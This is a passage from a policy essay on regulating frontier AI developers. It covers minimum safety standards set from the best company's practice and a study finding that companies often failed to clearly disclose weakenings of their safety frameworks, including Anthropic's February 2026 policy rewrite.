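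American air pollution law has worked roughly this way since 1990. For toxic pollutants, the limit for a new plant can't be weaker than what the best-controlled similar plant already achieves. The limit for existing plants must at least match the average of the best 12%, or of the best five where there are fewer than 30 plants. If there are only five frontier developers, the best-five average would include all of them, even the worst. The formula for new plants suits AI better, since nearly every important model is less than a year old.

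The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the regulator require more than the best company already does, since "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it". The regulator would use its own judgement instead of averaging industry custom. The floor could rise but never fall, though separating required techniques from safety margins should help to keep useless requirements from becoming permanent. The regulator could drop a required technique when a better one appeared, as long as the public was no less safe than before.

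That distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because the tests change too. If 2% of attacks succeed on this year's test and 5% succeed on next year's harder one, the filter may still have improved. The regulator would have to run both tests on the same model for at least one round to tell whether the floor has fallen.

### Whether companies would hide their improvements

A company may hide its best safety practices, or not develop them, if it knows they will become mandatory. When Soviet planners raised a factory's target after a good year, managers learned to hold back output. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

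The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the planners set each factory's target from its own past output, while an AI regulator would set a common minimum from the best company's practice. The company that closes accounts in two hours already meets the new minimum, so the change costs it almost nothing but costs its rivals a good deal. It may even lobby for the change, so the reviewer should check that the practice makes people safer and isn't just expensive for rivals to copy.

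The objection is stronger when a company is only experimenting. A developer might try delaying all answers to biology questions by an hour so that staff can check them, and find after a month that the delay frustrates chemists and catches no misuse. If a company could never withdraw a practice once a reviewer had seen it, a prudent company wouldn't try it. Reviewers could let a company register a practice as a trial for two rounds. During that time the company could drop the practice freely, and the regulator wouldn't count it towards the minimum.

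All five companies could also hold back together, since none falls below the minimum if nobody improves. A regulator can't do much about this if it relies only on what companies show it. Independent research helps, and so does a reviewer who looks through a company's records instead of waiting for it to volunteer its methods. For reports on automated AI research only, the blueprint would never penalize a company for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect one that corrected its own errors in good faith.

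Nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers hide safety improvements. They currently have more reason to advertise improvements than to hide them, because no law requires other developers to match one company's improvement.

### How companies revise their own promises

Without a common minimum, the content of California's standard depends largely on what each developer writes in its framework. The most detailed evidence on how developers change those documents comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected the public versions of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The collection includes 43 framework documents, nine related documents, and any explanations the companies published for their revisions. Zhu could not retrieve three known versions.

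Seven companies had revised their frameworks, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment was any statement that the company will, or may, do something. Each of 710 commitments was coded as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or new. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the scope of the promise, the threshold that triggers it, how firmly it binds the company, or what follows from a bad result. Zhu also assessed whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

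xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Under the strict reading, the companies' accounts failed to disclose 252 of them clearly, or 64%. This figure includes 134 cases in which the account mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to the commitment. Under the lenient reading, which excludes those cases, 118 changes, or 30%, went unmentioned.

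Some developers have only partly disclosed changes to their frameworks. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities in the revision that dropped a numerical threshold for accelerating AI research. Microsoft reported "adjusting" how often it updates its framework, when it had moved from every six months to every twelve. OpenAI's list of twelve changes did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep enabling external research and government access. By contrast, Meta openly reported that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

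Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and if those count as changes, the 230 make up just under half of the total. Companies failed to clearly disclose 70% of weakenings, against 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the weakenings.

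Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did the first pass of coding, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually. The other 466 were accepted after a spot-check of 45 found one error. Three further model runs disagreed with some of the results, so Zhu re-examined 249 rows. This lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. They largely agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material, but their agreement on how clearly the company had announced it fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. No other person coded the changes independently. The strict rate and the predominance of weakening changes look fairly solid, but the lenient rate could easily change again.

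Zhu suggests requiring developers to list each material change, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires only a justification. The EU Code asks signatories for a changelog saying how and why the framework changed, and to send each update to the AI Office within five business days. A company can satisfy either requirement with a general remark about a group of commitments. The rate of unclear disclosure was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, but they show no sign of improvement.

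A company could meet most of the new duty by publishing a redline, a copy that marks every alteration. Zhu traced one redlined revision of Anthropic's policy and found all five material changes marked, although the company's written summaries had left two of them unclear. The list of material changes is still worth having, because a redline doesn't show which alterations matter and may not make clear whether a change strengthens or weakens a promise. The list would take little work to produce. Regulators should also keep their own copies, because companies replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version label.

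Ayres and Braithwaite's book proposes an older and stronger version of the same idea. Companies would write their own rules and the state would enforce them, much as in SB 53, but a regulator would approve the rules first and could send weak ones back. If revisions also needed approval, a company would have to convince the regulator before relaxing a promise.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

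Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a hard test for any limit on weakening a standard, because the company argued openly for changing it. Under the previous version, Anthropic promised to pause training of a sufficiently capable model until it had adequate security. In Version 3.0, published in February 2026, it promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. The delay would end once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead.

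In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher risk levels. It aimed for "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were still difficult to meet, and separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do. The reasoning is that one company can't solve some of these problems alone, and that if it pauses while others continue, the danger remains.

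Zhu counted 86 material changes in this rewrite, which weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Anthropic normally publishes redlines but did not publish one for this revision, its largest. It instead published about 14,000 words of explanation, which under the strict reading left 58 of the changes unclear. Anthropic explained why it had dropped the promise to pause, but did not tell readers that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document.

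Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework may be the document that counts in law. It follows SB 53's wording closely, so California might have had no power to ask about the Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework has its own changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

A floor that could never be lowered would have blocked the rewrite if it had covered the company's own promises. It might also have prevented the original promise, since few companies would promise to pause if they could never withdraw the promise. It seems better to apply the floor only to the common minimum and let companies loosen anything above it after giving notice. A reviewer with a full list of the 86 changes could have objected to the minor ones that had nothing to do with competition. But Anthropic dropped its promise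 to pause because of its rivals, and only a duty that also bound those rivals would have removed that reason.

### When review should become lighter or end

A company should get a lighter review only after it has resolved the reviewer's findings, made accurate predictions, and kept its promises for at least one new model. The reviewer might then ask for shorter reports, or examine the company's governance every two years instead of every year. Relaxing the review one subject at a time is safer than relaxing all of it, since a developer with an excellent record on biology may have a poor one on containing its agents. The company should keep reporting incidents regardless, and an incident or a model with a new capability should bring back the full review.

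American judges supervising public bodies look for a lasting remedy before they end their supervision. An AI developer's remedy may last only until its next model, so under that test, review of a developer would rarely end. A sunset clause instead ends review on a set date. The blueprint's whole scheme would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The later years would include reviews of how well each part worked, and the Government Accountability Office would examine each function before the nine years were over.

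A deadline forces legislators to look at the evidence and gives officials a reason to collect some, which the child welfare reviews lacked for 25 years. But Congress often fails to act for reasons unrelated to the merits, and companies could wait for the scheme to expire. Nine years is a long time to keep a bad scheme in a field that changes this quickly, so a first evaluation after three years would be more useful. The clause could also apply only to the discretionary powers, such as emergency orders, so that a deadlocked Congress wouldn't end incident reporting by accident.

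SB 53 has no expiry date. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, Illinois's emergency agency must report every year from January 2029 and may recommend changes to the state's act, but legislators are free to ignore them.

Reviews can also cover less over time as their results become rules. If every company has met the same expectation for several rounds, and an inspector could check it in an afternoon, the regulator should make it a rule and stop discussing it in reviews. A practice that has barely changed over three years of reviews would probably last long enough to justify the work of writing the rule. The duty to list every change to a framework could become a rule now.

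Each new rule should have its own expiry date, perhaps three years away, so that the regulator has to confirm that it still helps. To maintain the floor on safety margins after a rule expires, reviewers should again ask each company how it achieves the result the rule required.
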